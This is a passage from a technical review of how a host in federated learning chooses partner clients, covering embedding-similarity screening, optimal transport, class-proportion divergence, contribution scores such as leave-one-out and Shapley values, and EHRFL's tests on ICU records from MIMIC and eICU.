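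Noise instead makes clients look more alike in *PQFed* (Yue, Li and colleagues, 2025), a method that screens clients for a single target client and was tested on images. Each client adds noise to every record's representation and sends the results to the server, which sorts the records into clusters and compares clients by the share of their records in each cluster. In the CIFAR-10 test, the most dissimilar client was at a distance of 1.16 from the target client without noise. This distance fell to 0.93 at ε = 10 and to 0.28 with the stronger noise at ε = 1, because the noise scattered every client's records across the clusters.

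Yue and colleagues preferred ε = 10 for this reason. They also tested an attack in which the server tries to tell whether a given record is in a client's dataset. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the attack identified about 20% of the records at ε = 10 and all of them at ε = 100. The formal protection is weaker than the stated ε suggests because they set the noise separately for each of the 50 numbers in a representation. For a whole record, ε = 10 may guarantee only as much privacy as ε = 500. EHRFL can offer ε = 1 with little distortion for a large hospital because it adds noise once, to an average over thousands of patients.

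### What the host saves by excluding clients

Kim and colleagues recommend screening mainly because it cuts costs. In their model, the host pays for the use of each client's data and for network infrastructure, so costs grow with the number of participants. If the host keeps K of N candidates, it avoids these costs for the other N − K.

Their training runs for up to 300 rounds, with one pass through each client's records per round. If a host keeps 5 of 19 candidates, excluding the other 14 saves up to 8,400 transfers of the model (two per client in each round) and 4,200 rounds of local training, as well as 14 payments for data. Screening requires the host to send the model to all 19 candidates once, and each candidate to run it once over its patients without training. The host also has to train alone first, but it would want a local-only model for comparison anyway.

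Even candidates that are rejected must pick out the right patients, convert their records to text, and install and run the software. They may also need legal approval to release even a noisy average. Converting records to text takes less work than converting them to a common format, but a candidate does most of the preparation before learning whether the host wants its data.

### Differences that averaging hides

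Suppose one number in the embedding rises from 0 to 1 with the severity of a patient's illness, and the other numbers are the same for everyone. Half of the host's patients are at 0.1 and half at 0.9, while all of a candidate's patients are at 0.5. Both averages are 0.5, so the candidate gets a perfect score by cosine similarity and Euclidean distance, although none of its patients resembles any of the host's. KL divergence might show a slight difference, because each hospital applies softmax, which is not linear, before averaging. If the risk of death rises steadily with severity, the candidate's records may still be useful. If the risk stays low up to a point and then jumps, they could mislead the model about both of the host's groups.

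An average can also hide good data. Suppose the host is a specialist clinic whose patients are all at 0.9. A general hospital has 2,000 such patients and 8,000 at 0.4, so its average is 0.5. A small hospital has 500 patients, all at 0.7. The small hospital's average is closer to the clinic's, with a gap of 0.2 rather than 0.4, but only the general hospital has patients like the clinic's. Rejecting the general hospital may still be right if it would train on all 10,000 patients, since most of them are unlike the clinic's. Admitting it with only the 2,000 similar patients would be better. Yue and colleagues suggest such partial admission as future work and point out that it would leave less data for training.

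The recorded outcome isn't used to calculate an embedding, so comparing embeddings cannot detect concept shift. Suppose the host and a candidate each have 1,000 patients, with identical records for the first 12 hours, and 100 patients at each hospital die within two weeks. The host counts all 100 deaths, but the candidate counts only the 60 that happened in the hospital. Any similarity measure would give the candidate a perfect score, but a model trained on both sets of records would learn an average risk of 8%, while the host's true risk is 10%.

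In some newer methods, clients send more than one average. In *FMCL* (Ali and Brattain, 2026), each client calculates a separate average for every class, such as benign and malignant tumours, and reports each class's share of its data. For each class two clients have in common, the server finds the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between their averages. It then takes a weighted mean of these distances, weighting each class by the smaller of its shares at the two clients. Finally, it divides the mean by the sum of the weights, so clients with different class proportions end up further apart. For example, suppose the distance within each class is 0.05. Two clients with the same proportions are 0.05 apart. If one client's tumours are 90% benign and the other's are 10% benign, the weights sum to 0.2 and the distance becomes 0.25.

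Class averages would help the host only slightly in detecting that the candidate defines death differently. Suppose the patients who die are at 0.8 on the severity scale and the others at 0.3. The candidate counts 40 patients who died elsewhere as survivors, which raises the survivors' average only from 0.30 to 0.32. The reported death rates, 10% and 6%, differ more clearly, but the host could not tell whether the candidate counts deaths differently or has fewer of them.

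Class averages also require more noise for the same privacy, because each covers fewer patients. If 1.6% of a hospital's 20,000 patients die within a day, the average for that class covers 320 people. With EHRFL's settings and embeddings of 128 numbers, the noise added to that average would have a length of about 0.17, compared with 0.003 for the average of all patients.

### The choice of encoder

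EHRFL trains the encoder, the part of the model that produces the embeddings, on the host's data. This usefully focuses the comparison on features that matter for the host's predictions. But a host with few patients will train a poor encoder, and small hosts stand to gain most from federation. An encoder trained at a hospital without transplant patients may also place another hospital's transplant patients almost anywhere in the embedding space, since nothing in its training determined where they belong.

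Differences in record-keeping can look like differences between patients. EHRFL replaces codes with text descriptions but keeps each hospital's own names for tables and fields. If the host calls a table "labevents" and a candidate calls it "lab", the encoder has not been trained on the candidate's name. A low similarity score may then reflect the candidate's database software, which matters less than its patients because joint training can teach the model both formats.

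The ranking also depends on which participant is the host. Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance are symmetric, but if two hospitals each acted as host, they would train different encoders and could reach different conclusions about each other. This may be appropriate, since one hospital's data can be more useful to the other than the reverse. For a similar reason, *FedCCA* (2026) selects partners for each client separately by feature similarity, and a client need not choose the clients that chose it. However, the method repeats the comparison in every round, so it needs candidates that are already taking part.

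Ali and Brattain avoid the host's encoder by using large models that others have already trained on broad collections of images. They leave these models unchanged and use them only to compare clients. To see how much the encoder matters, they also tested FECFL, an earlier method that represents each client by a single average. Both methods sort clients into groups and train one model per group. The table gives their accuracy in per cent:

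| Images | FECFL, random encoder | FECFL, pretrained encoder | FMCL, pretrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 61.0 | 73.2 | 91.4 |
| Lung tissue | 53.5 | 81.1 | 91.0 |
| Everyday objects | 54.9 | 70.0 | 73.2 |

Replacing random weights with a pretrained encoder added between 12 and 28 points. Replacing the single average with class averages, along with using the new distance, added 18 points on breast ultrasound but only 3 on everyday objects. The test favours FMCL because Ali and Brattain created the clients by giving them different proportions of each class, which is what FMCL's distance measures most directly. There were also only 39 breast images per client. Random weights are a much weaker baseline than an encoder the host has trained for the task, like EHRFL's. A pretrained encoder may do worse than the host's if it represents differences that don't matter to the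 host, such as the make of the scanner.

Yue and colleagues also use an encoder from outside the federation. Their server fits a principal component analysis, a simple statistical summary, to 500 public images and sends it to all clients. The host therefore doesn't have to reveal a model trained on its patients, but the method works only if someone has suitable public data.

### Where to draw the line

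EHRFL ranks candidate participants by their similarity to the host but does not show how many to keep. In the experiments, Kim and colleagues fixed that number in advance and kept the most similar candidates. A cosine similarity of 0.93 has no fixed relation to the host's error, so the host cannot compare it with the break-even gap from the theory. That gap also depends on how many records the host has, which the similarity score does not take into account.

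Other methods set a limit that depends on the pool of candidates. *S-VOTE* (2025), which compares the clients' model weights instead of embeddings, keeps clients whose cosine similarity is at least μ + τσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the similarities and τ is a number the user sets in advance. At τ = 0, the rule excludes every client below the average, even if all of them would help. Yue and colleagues set the limit by hand at between 30% and 60% of the largest distance. If the candidates are at distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, a 30% limit admits only the first. Adding a candidate at a distance of 2.0 raises the limit from 0.3 to 0.6, so the same rule admits three.

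Ali and Brattain choose the number of groups based on the data. Their algorithm tries several numbers and looks for groups whose members are close to each other and far from the next group, but it uses fixed thresholds to decide which numbers to try. Well-separated groups are also not necessarily useful, because a host with little data might do best to combine two of them.

A host can use its own data to judge how large a difference between datasets indicates a mismatch. In *Clustered Federated Learning via Embedding Distributions* (2025), clients exchange encoders in pairs, and each client runs both encoders on its own data. The method then compares whole distributions of embeddings, so it can detect differences in spread that an average hides. Each client also measures the distance between its training data and its held-out validation data. If another client's data are about equally far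 from its training data, both clients' data probably come from the same distribution. Using held-out data as the baseline also accounts for the possibility that an encoder may represent the records it was trained on differently from new ones. The user still has to choose a tolerance, and the method tests whether two clients' data come from the same distribution, which is a stricter condition than whether one client's data would help the other.

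Yue and colleagues also propose a method without a cut-off. The target client trains with the most similar client first, continues training the resulting model with the next most similar, and stops when accuracy on its own test set falls. This measures each client's usefulness directly, but a chance drop in accuracy can end training too soon. In their CIFAR-10 run with FedAvg, accuracy first fell at the seventh client, from 70.33% to 69.67%, a difference of two images in a test set of 300. The target client also needs a second test set for an unbiased final score, because it has used the first to choose its partners.

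No cut-off helps much if the scores carry little information. Xie and colleagues compared clients by their proportions of each image class. When all clients had nearly the same proportions, the ranking hardly distinguished them, but the method kept picking the same few. The scores worked best when some clients had only the host's classes and the rest had only other classes, and less well when the classes partly overlapped, as they would in most hospitals. A host should therefore look at the gaps between scores as well as their order, and check whether the order stays the same when it recalculates the scores on random halves of its own patients.

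### False and mistaken reports

The host receives only a noisy average from each candidate and cannot check it against the candidate's records. A candidate that expects payment for its data has a reason to appear similar. Suppose the host's average on the severity scale is 0.8, and a candidate has 500 patients at 0.8 and 500 at 0.2, for a true average of 0.5. If the candidate calculates its average from the first 500 only, it matches the host's, and the candidate can then train on all 1,000.

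EHRFL makes this somewhat harder because the host's average never leaves the host, so a candidate cannot copy it. But the candidate has the host's model, so it could select the patients for whom the model's predictions are most accurate, who are probably the most like the host's patients. A candidate can also cause the problem by accident, for example by including the wrong years or leaving out a ward.

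*Privacy-Preserving Dataset Combination* (2025) proposes that hospitals calculate a score based on KL divergence by secure multiparty computation, which lets two parties compute a result from both datasets without showing them to each other. This hides the data without adding noise, so it would not put small hospitals at a disadvantage. But under the security model the paper assumes, even this stronger cryptography does not stop a dishonest party from entering false data. Yue and colleagues do not consider dishonest clients either, only a server that follows the rules but tries to learn about the data.

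A host could ask for an audit, in which an independent party recalculates the average from the candidate's records. The host could also use a small set of its own records to test each client's updates during training, as Xie and colleagues do. A false average would not help a client pass that test, but the host can run it only after spending the resources to admit the client.

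## Experiments on image data divided among artificial clients

To test a rule for choosing partners, a researcher needs to know which partners are good ones. Nobody knows this about real hospitals, so most experiments use artificial clients. The researcher divides a public collection of labelled images among these clients, and so knows exactly how they differ and which grouping a good rule should find. In *Federated Dataset Simulation*, Siomos, Ngo and colleagues (2026) also justify artificial clients on practical grounds, because few datasets come from real federations and collecting more is slow and expensive.

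Researchers usually create label shift by giving each client different class proportions. They draw these proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how uneven they are. With ten classes and α = 0.1, one or two classes typically make up most of a client's images. At α = 2, most clients have a fair number of images from most classes.

This recipe makes negative transfer more likely. A client with mostly two classes has an easy task because its model only has to tell those two apart, while a shared model must distinguish all ten. Mueller and Street found that on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, an ensemble of all the clients' models did worse than the local-only model for 87% of clients at α = 0.5 and for 98% at α = 0.1.

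### A classifier that guesses where an example came from

The error bound of Bao and colleagues includes a distance between two clients' data, defined as the largest difference in error rate that any model of the chosen type could have between the two datasets. Trying every model is impossible, so their method, FedCollab, estimates this distance by training a small classifier to guess which of the two clients a labelled example came from.

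Measuring the distance between two clients' data is closely related to guessing which client an example came from. Suppose a model is wrong on 80% of client i's examples and 10% of client j's. If we guess i whenever the model is wrong and j whenever it is right, we are correct for 80% of i's examples and 90% of j's, or 85% on average. Doubling 0.85 and subtracting 1 gives 0.70, which is the difference between the two error rates. We can therefore calculate the distance from the accuracy of the best possible classifier of origin.

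1. The two clients set aside equal numbers of labelled examples for training and keep others for testing.
2. One client marks all its examples 1 and the other marks all its examples 0.
3. They train a two-layer network with FedAvg to predict the mark from the image and its label together.
4. They measure the share of correct guesses on each client's test examples and average the two shares. If the average is b, the estimated distance is 2b − 1.

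The distance is 0 when the classifier guesses at random (b = 0.5) and 1 when it classifies perfectly. A poorly trained classifier lowers the measured distance, which makes the clients look more alike than they are.

The classifier receives the label, so it can detect concept shift, which a comparison of embeddings cannot, but the signal may be faint. In the earlier example of two hospitals with identical patients, the host recorded 100 deaths among 1,000 patients and the candidate 60. The best rule is to guess "host" for every recorded death and "candidate" for every survivor. This is right for 10% of the host's patients and 94% of the candidate's, or 52% on average, so the distance is 0.04. With 200 test patients from each hospital, its standard error would be about 0.03, so the difference could easily go unnoticed.

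FedCollab trains a classifier for every pair of clients it compares, so 20 clients need 190 classifiers. In one test, this added about 5% to the computation and 18% to the communication. A host with 19 candidates would need only 19 classifiers, but each candidate would have to train one jointly with the host. EHRFL needs only one average from each candidate.

The server then searches for the coalitions with the lowest total error bound. It starts with every client alone and moves one client at a time to the coalition that lowers the total most, until no move helps. Many searches miss the best grouping, so the server repeats the search in different random orders. Each search takes about a tenth of a second because it doesn't require training a model.

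### FedCollab with three kinds of shift

Bao and colleagues tested this on 20 clients in four groups of five. Ten clients had many images and ten had few. Each test used one kind of shift:

- Label shift, with pictures of clothing from the FashionMNIST collection. The groups had different mixtures of classes, and some groups had no classes in common.
- Feature shift, with CIFAR-10. Bao and colleagues rotated the photographs by 25° in one direction for the first group and in the other direction for the second. For the remaining two groups they used 155°.
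- Concept shift, with CIFAR-100, whose images they sorted into 20 broad categories. They shuffled the category names differently for each group. The first group's names agreed with the second group's for 14 categories and with the other two groups' for none.

Under label shift, the local-only models averaged 86.05% accuracy. FedProx reached only 46.70% when all 20 clients trained together, but 92.39% when each client trained within the coalition FedCollab chose.

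The experiment's design probably explains most of the collapse to 46.70%. The large clients had 2,100 training images each and the small ones 14, so the small clients together held 0.7% of the images. A shared model could fail on their classes with almost no increase in its overall training error. If it scored about 93% for the large clients and close to zero for the small ones, the average would be about 46%. Bao and colleagues also report that most of the clients that lost by joining were small. In the theory, small hosts have the most to gain from others' data, but in this experiment they were outweighed by clients with different classes and 150 times as many images.

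Rotation did less damage. Under feature shift, training with everyone beat local-only training on average, though coalitions did better still.

Personalised methods did not remove the need to choose partners. Under label shift, Ditto, one such method, scored 68.73% with all clients and 92.55% within FedCollab's coalitions, where plain FedAvg scored almost the same (92.45%). Bao and colleagues suggest that a client should choose its partners before deciding how to work with them.

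They also removed each component of the method in turn, again under label shift with FedAvg. When FedCollab treated all clients as equally large, accuracy fell from 92.45% to 90.31% because it split up small clients that did better together. When it treated all clients as equally far apart, accuracy fell to 67.79%, well below local-only training, because it grouped clients with no classes in common. Only 19% of clients then beat their local-only models. Distance mattered far more than quantity here, but the differences between groups were extreme and easy to detect.

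### Comparing weights, gradients and losses

Other methods infer the similarity of clients' data from their models. Some compare the trained weights, others compare gradients, and IFCA offers each client several models and lets it join the group whose model has the lowest loss on its data. Bao and colleagues ran four such methods on the same clients. The table gives average accuracy in per cent:

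| Method | Basis for grouping | Label shift | Feature shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local-only | none | 86.05 | 38.65 | 29.82 |
| FeSEM | weights | 56.79 | 42.73 | 31.92 |
| KMeans | weights | 69.30 | 48.61 | 34.24 |
| FedCluster | gradients | 92.07 | 44.86 | 29.23 |
| IFCA | losses | 91.49 | 49.78 | 30.74 |
| FedCollab | guesses of origin | 92.45 | 52.61 | 40.94 |

Weights are a poor guide to similarity because two networks can do the same calculation with their internal units in a different order, which makes their weights look unrelated. In FeSEM, the distances between clients depended mostly on the random starting weights. Comparing only the direction of the weights does not solve the problem, because two models can have a high cosine similarity and still behave very differently (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Leave-One-Out*).

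Methods based on gradients and losses worked almost as well as FedCollab under label shift, but under concept shift they improved little or not at all on local-only training. IFCA also tended to form just two groups, one of large clients and one of small clients. It ignores how much data each client has, so it did not account for the large clients' ability to be more selective.

FedCollab had an advantage in this test because it sorts clients into groups, and these clients fell into clearly separate groups. Real hospitals may differ by degrees, with no natural place to divide them.

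### Matching examples by optimal transport

Elhussein and Gürsoy (2024), in *A Universal Metric of Dataset Similarity for Cross-silo Federated Learning*, compare two labelled datasets example by example. They use optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match the examples in one dataset to those in the other. The score is

score = (1/3) Σᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ [1 − cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) + H²(yᵢ, yⱼ)].

Here πᵢⱼ is the share of the matching that links example i at one site to example j at the other, and the method chooses these shares to minimize the total. The cosine term compares the two examples' features and lies between 0 and 2. H², the squared Hellinger distance, compares their classes. The method treats each class as a normal distribution of features, and H² is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Dividing by 3 keeps the score between 0 and 1, with low scores for similar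 datasets.

Matching individuals can reveal differences in spread that an average hides, but the formula ignores class names. If two sites had the same images and one swapped the names "benign" and "malignant", the score would stay the same, though joint training would be disastrous. FedCollab's classifier would detect the swap.

Elhussein and Gürsoy trained models on pairs of sites from seven datasets. FedAvg generally beat single-site training when the score was 0.2 or lower and did worse when it was 0.3 or higher. In the two datasets of medical images from real sites, the score reflected the equipment. Two hospitals that scanned brains with similar Philips machines scored 0.08 against each other, while each scored about 0.3 against a site with a GE machine. Skin images from one device in Vienna scored 0.15 against images from Barcelona but 0.25 against images from another of the Vienna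 group's devices.

The range from 0.2 to 0.3 is only a rough guide to where to set the cut-off, mainly for hosts with about as much data as those tested. Each dataset supplied only three to six pairs of sites, and a single cut-off for all datasets conflicts with the theory, in which the tolerable distance shrinks as the host's own data grow. An accurate score also required about 1,000 examples.

### Comparing class proportions

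A simpler approach is to compare how common each class is at each client. A widely used measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). If P and Q are two clients' class proportions and M is their average, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where KL is the KL divergence. With natural logarithms, JSD is 0 for identical proportions and 0.69 for clients with no class in common.

Famá, Kalalas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Data Similarity for Efficient Federated Learning*, tested nine measures of this kind on 100 clients with handwritten digits. They wanted to train one model for all clients using as little energy as possible, so they grouped similar clients and selected only one from each group per round. A host that screens for similarity instead uses the same scores to select clients that are similar.

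When the data were divided very unevenly among clients (α = 0.05), selecting two clients per round by Wasserstein distance, one of the nine measures, took 46 rounds to reach 97% accuracy, while selecting two at random took 215. At α = 0.1, however, Wasserstein selection took 127 rounds and random selection 106, and at α = 2 they took 14 and 13. The result at α = 0.05 also needs checking, because seven of the nine measures have exactly the same average of 45.8 rounds, although most of them used about ten clients per round rather than two.

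*Data Heterogeneity-Aware Client Selection for Federated Learning in Wireless Networks* (2025) also aims to train a model for everyone, but its method favours clients whose class proportions resemble those of all clients combined. On FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, the method beat random selection when the limit on divergence was strict. As the limit was loosened, the method's accuracy fell towards that of random selection.

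Xie and colleagues tested class proportions for the purpose that matters to a host, which is to do well on its own target. They gave 20 clients CIFAR-10 images in four ways:

1. The host's target had two classes, and every client had all ten in nearly equal numbers.
2. The target had five classes, and the clients were as before.
3. Some clients had only the target's classes, in similar proportions, and the others had only the remaining classes.
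4. Every client had its own random mixture, with α = 0.1.

In the first case, JSD is about 0.42 for every client. In the third, it is close to 0 for the relevant clients and 0.69 for the rest. The fourth case is harder, because a client may have many images from one of the target's classes and none from another.

### Testing each update on the host's own data

As a rival to similarity, Xie and colleagues developed DIC-KT, which measures whether each client's update helps the host. The host keeps a small labelled sample from its target distribution. In each round, it first averages all the updated models as in FedAvg. If client c has weight w_c and returns the model θ_c, and the average of all the models is θ̄, then the average without c is

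θ₋c = (θ̄ − w_c θ_c) / (1 − w_c).

In the first section's example, the average of the three hospitals was 0.28, and hospital C had a weight of 0.6 and a value of 0.10. Without C, the average is (0.28 − 0.06)/0.4 = 0.55. The host calculates this without further training.

The host then calculates the loss L of both averages on its sample. Client c's contribution in that round is

Δ_c = L(θ₋c) − L(θ̄).

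A positive value means that the loss rises without the client, so its update helps. The host turns these differences into weights using

λ_c ∝ (max(Δ_c, 0) + ε^(1/|Δ_c|))^η,

where ε is a small constant and η controls how strongly the host favours the best clients. A harmful client keeps a weight above zero, but a negligible one. With ε = 0.01, η = 1 and Δ_c = −0.05, the figure before scaling is 10⁻⁴⁰. Finally, the host keeps the clients with the highest weights and averages their models for the next round.

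The table gives the accuracy on the host's target, in per cent, for three ways of selecting clients. In the rows marked "separate", only four of the 20 clients had the target's classes.

| Clients' classes | Clients kept per round | Random choice | Class proportions (JSD) | DIC-KT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 4 | 14.76 | 80.12 | 79.32 |
| Separate | 10 | 46.70 | 54.67 | 56.05 |
| Overlapping, α = 0.1 | 5 | 68.29 | 80.58 | 92.80 |
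| Overlapping, α = 0.5 | 5 | 83.32 | 83.42 | 85.39 |
| Overlapping, α = 2 | 5 | 85.14 | 83.21 | 85.51 |

When the relevant clients were clearly separate, selecting by similarity did as well as DIC-KT at a selection ratio of 0.2 (four clients of 20). When the classes overlapped only partly, at α = 0.1, it did 12 points worse than DIC-KT. At α = 2, almost any client was suitable, and selecting by similarity did slightly worse than choosing at random.

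In the second row, the host had to select ten partners but only four clients were suitable, so both methods included irrelevant clients and each lost more than 20 points. A good ranking did not prevent this loss because the number of partners was set too high.

The size of DIC-KT's lead is uncertain because Xie and colleagues report two different sets of results for the setting with α = 0.1 and five clients. DIC-KT scores 92.80% in the first set and 90.27% in the second, and random choice scores 68.29% and 56.46%, while similarity scores 80.58% in both. DIC-KT therefore leads similarity by either 12.2 or 9.7 points. The margins of error do not resolve this discrepancy, because they describe variation over the last ten rounds of training, not between repeated runs.

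DIC-KT also used more information than screening by class proportions, which needs only a few numbers from each client. In the published algorithm, every available client trains and sends its model before the host decides which ones to keep. The results include no local-only model, so they cannot show whether the host would have done better training alone.

The host needed only a small sample. Accuracy dropped substantially with 10 examples, but with about 50 it was close to the accuracy with 500 or 2,000. A hospital would probably need more than 50, because if 10% of patients die, a sample of that size contains about five deaths, and each client's measured contribution would depend heavily on those five patients.

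### Sharing out the credit among clients

DIC-KT's formula is a fast version of the leave-one-out comparison. Even with full retraining, that comparison can mislead, because it considers each client only as the last to join. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) contrasts it with the Shapley value, which accounts for interactions between clients. This measure from game theory averages a client's effect over every group it could join:

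φ(k) = (1/K) Σ_S [v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S)] / C(K − 1, |S|).

Here K is the number of candidates, S runs over all groups without candidate k, and v(S) is the host's result with group S. C(K − 1, |S|) is the number of those groups that are the same size as S.

In the first section's invented scores, hospital A had an AUROC of 0.80 alone, 0.85 with B, 0.79 with C and 0.83 with both. B adds 0.05 if it joins first and 0.04 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.045. C's Shapley value is −0.015, the average of −0.01 and −0.02. The two values sum to 0.03, A's total gain from the federation, while the leave-one-out scores, 0.04 for B and −0.02 for C, sum to 0.02.

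The difference is larger for duplicates, because leave-one-out makes both look dispensable. Suppose B had a twin, and A scored 0.85 with either or both of them. Each twin's leave-one-out score would be zero, so a host that dropped every client without a positive score would lose both and fall back to 0.80. Each twin's Shapley value, by contrast, is 0.025.

Leave-one-out and Shapley values can both give a positive value to partners that pairwise screening would reject. In the theory section's example, two clients had opposite biases. Either one alone made the host's squared error 9.5 times as large, while both together reduced it to 0.36 of the original. Removing either client from the pair would therefore raise the error by 9.14 times the original, which gives each a very high leave-one-out value. The Shapley value averages this benefit with the harm each client does when it joins the host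 alone, so it is smaller but still positive, at (−8.5 + 9.14)/2 = 0.32 for each.

The exact Shapley value requires a trained model for every possible group of clients, so researchers usually approximate it by combining the updates from a single training run in different ways. In *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) found that these scores changed substantially when the server combined updates using a method for mixed or unreliable clients instead of FedAvg, even if every client was honest.

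Pejo and colleagues also examined a less computationally demanding score, based on the cosine similarity between each client's update and the combined update. This score can favor exactly the wrong client for a host. In the three-hospital example, A's update was +0.20, B's +0.10 and C's −0.30, and the combined update was −0.12. Only C's update points in the same direction as the combined one, because C dominates the average. C would therefore get the best score, and A, the host, would get one of the worst.

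Many federations also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that reveals the sum of the updates but not the individual ones. This protects patients but prevents the host from removing one client's update from the average. As Jaramillo Velez and colleagues explain, only the client can do that, so it would have to report its own score and could exaggerate it. They propose scoring each client using only the other clients' reports. Each of the other clients compares the full model with one that contains only its own update, and compares the model without its update with the starting model. Only the scored client's update contributes to the difference in every comparison, so the average mainly reflects its contribution. On medical images and CIFAR-10, this method's ranking of clients was closer to the Shapley value's ranking than leave-one-out's was.

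### How artificial clients differ from real ones

Artificial label shift is often far stronger than natural label shift. Siomos and colleagues examined three image collections that came already divided: skin images from six sources, handwriting from different writers, and pictures of office objects from four sources. The average JSD between clients' class proportions was between 0.01 and 0.13. When they divided two other collections artificially with α = 0.1, the average was between 0.56 and 0.59.

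The gap may be larger for hospitals that predict a yes-or-no outcome. In Mueller and Street's study, the JSD between the hospitals with the lowest and highest death rates, 6% and 23%, is only about 0.03. Every hospital has both deaths and survivors, so relevant and irrelevant clients always share classes, whereas similarity worked best when they shared none.

Dirichlet splits also leave out differences between clients' images of the same class. Two hospitals, for example, may use different scanners or treat different kinds of patient with the same diagnosis. Siomos and colleagues argue that rotating images or adding noise is a weak substitute because a model can easily learn to ignore such changes. They instead grouped images into clients using embeddings from a pretrained model, so the clients' images differed in content. This changed which training methods performed best. FedSAM came last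 of seven methods under label shift when training started from random weights, but first with the new clients.

That test compared ways of combining updates, but rules for choosing clients could be just as sensitive. The new clients would also be too easy a test of embedding similarity if a host screened them with the same embeddings the researcher used to create them.

Some visible differences between clients' images do much less harm than others. When Siomos and colleagues divided one collection by the main object in each picture, FedAvg's accuracy fell by 6.95 points compared with a random division. Dividing the same images by time of day lowered it by only 2.47 points. A similarity score that weighted both differences equally would reject some useful partners.

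Constructed splits help expose a method's faults. A hospital has little reason to trust a rule that cannot find suitable partners among 20 clients in four clean groups, and the methods that compare weights failed to do so. Success on such clients is weaker evidence than failure, because the researcher has decided how many suitable partners there are and how unsuitable the others are. For the same reason, these experiments cannot show how often a real candidate would harm a host, or how much the host would gain by excluding that candidate.

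## The test on intensive-care records

Kim and colleagues tested EHRFL on hospital records, whose differences arose in practice and not in a researcher's design, although they still had to decide where one client ended and the next began. They used about 153,000 intensive-care stays from three public databases. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV both come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, while eICU covers hospitals across the United States. The five clients were:

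- MIMIC-III-MV, with 20,288 patients whose records the Boston hospital kept in a system called MetaVision.
- MIMIC-III-CV, with 24,710 patients from the same hospital, recorded in a different system, CareVue.
- MIMIC-IV, with 34,888 patients, again from the same hospital. To avoid overlap with MIMIC-III, this client has no data from 2008 to 2012.
- eICU-West, with 27,656 patients from hospitals in the western United States.
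- eICU-South, with 45,379 patients from hospitals in the South.

Each client served in turn as the host, with the other four as candidates. The model had 12 tasks. Five were yes-or-no predictions, such as whether the patient would die within a day or return to intensive care before leaving the hospital. Six were to sort patients into classes, for instance by creatinine level or discharge destination. The last was to predict which of 18 categories of diagnosis would apply. A host's score was its average AUROC over the 12 tasks.

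With only four candidates, Kim and colleagues could train each host with every possible group of partners: four groups of one, six of two, four of three, and one of all four. This let them compare the screened group with every other group of the same size, which would be impractical with 19 candidates.

They did this with four training methods: FedAvg, FedProx, FedBN and FedPxN. In FedBN, each client keeps its own normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers inside the network, and shares the rest. FedPxN combines FedProx and FedBN. They ran each experiment three times, each time with new starting weights and a new random division of the records into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

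### What each host gained from federation

The table gives each host's score, averaged over the four training methods. When a host has one, two or three partners, they are the candidates with the highest cosine similarity to it.

| Host | Local-only | One partner | Two partners | Three partners | All four partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III-MV | 0.802 | 0.810 | 0.813 | 0.814 | 0.813 |
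| MIMIC-III-CV | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.796 | 0.796 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.812 | 0.813 |
| eICU-West | 0.770 | 0.784 | 0.783 | 0.787 | 0.782 |
| eICU-South | 0.775 | 0.778 | 0.777 | 0.778 | 0.777 |

Federation with all four partners clearly helped two hosts. MIMIC-III-MV gained 0.011 and eICU-West gained 0.012, each with a standard error of about 0.004 if the runs were independent. The other three hosts stayed within 0.003 of their local-only scores, with or without screening.

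MIMIC-III-MV has the fewest patients and eICU-South the most, which roughly fits the theory that small hosts gain most. MIMIC-III-CV does not fit, since it is the second smallest but gained nothing. MedTech Spectrum's *Federated AI models enable hospitals to train across decentralised patient records* describes a separate study of larger, general-purpose models for health records. In that study too, training across sites helped most when a hospital had little data of its own.

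Most of the improvement in that study came within five to ten rounds of training. If the same were true of EHRFL, screening would save much less computation than the 300-round limit suggests. Excluding 14 of 19 candidates would avoid about 280 transfers of the model over ten rounds, compared with 8,400 over 300. Avoided payments for data would then be a larger part of the saving.

For MIMIC-III-CV, screening avoided the loss from training with everyone but gave no gain over training alone. The host scored 0.799 alone, 0.796 with everyone, and 0.799 with its one or two most similar partners. The loss with everyone is small enough to be chance, but the results with single partners are stronger evidence of harm. With a single partner, the host averaged 0.792 across the four possible choices. Since the most similar partner gave 0.799, the other three must have averaged about 0.790, well below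 the host's score alone.

MIMIC-IV also scored as well alone as in any screened federation. If screening is meant to save money, these two hosts would have saved the most by not federating. A host cannot learn this from a similarity ranking, because some candidate always ranks first, whether or not it would help. The host trains a local-only model in the first step of EHRFL, but it cannot compare that model with a federated one until at least one partner has joined.

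Screening was more useful to eICU-West. Its most similar partner alone raised the score from 0.770 to 0.784, slightly more than all four partners together did. The host could therefore have had the full benefit of federation while paying for only one partner.

Kim and colleagues also argue from these results that more partners are not always better. With MIMIC-III-MV as host, the best single partner gave a score of 0.812, while groups with two partners averaged 0.808, but this compares a best case with an average. The averages for that host rise with each added partner, from 0.806 with one to 0.808 with two, 0.811 with three and 0.813 with four. For the other hosts, the averages rise or barely change. A host that could not tell which candidates were better would have had little reason to leave any out, except to save money.

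### Thirteen cases out of fifteen

The main claim for EHRFL is that a host can exclude clients without losing accuracy. Five hosts and three group sizes give 15 cases. In 13 of them, the screened federation scored at least as high as the federation of all five clients, whichever of the three similarity measures the host used.

With cosine similarity, ten of the 13 cases are improvements and three are ties. Most of the differences are tiny, with the two scores within 0.001 of each other in ten of the 15 cases. Screening scores 0.001 higher on average. The largest gain is 0.005, for eICU-West with three partners, and the largest loss is 0.003, for MIMIC-III-MV with one partner.

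The standard deviations over the three runs range from 0.002 to 0.009. The largest gain is 0.005, and the two scores being compared each have a standard deviation of 0.006. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.005, so chance could easily produce a gain of this size.

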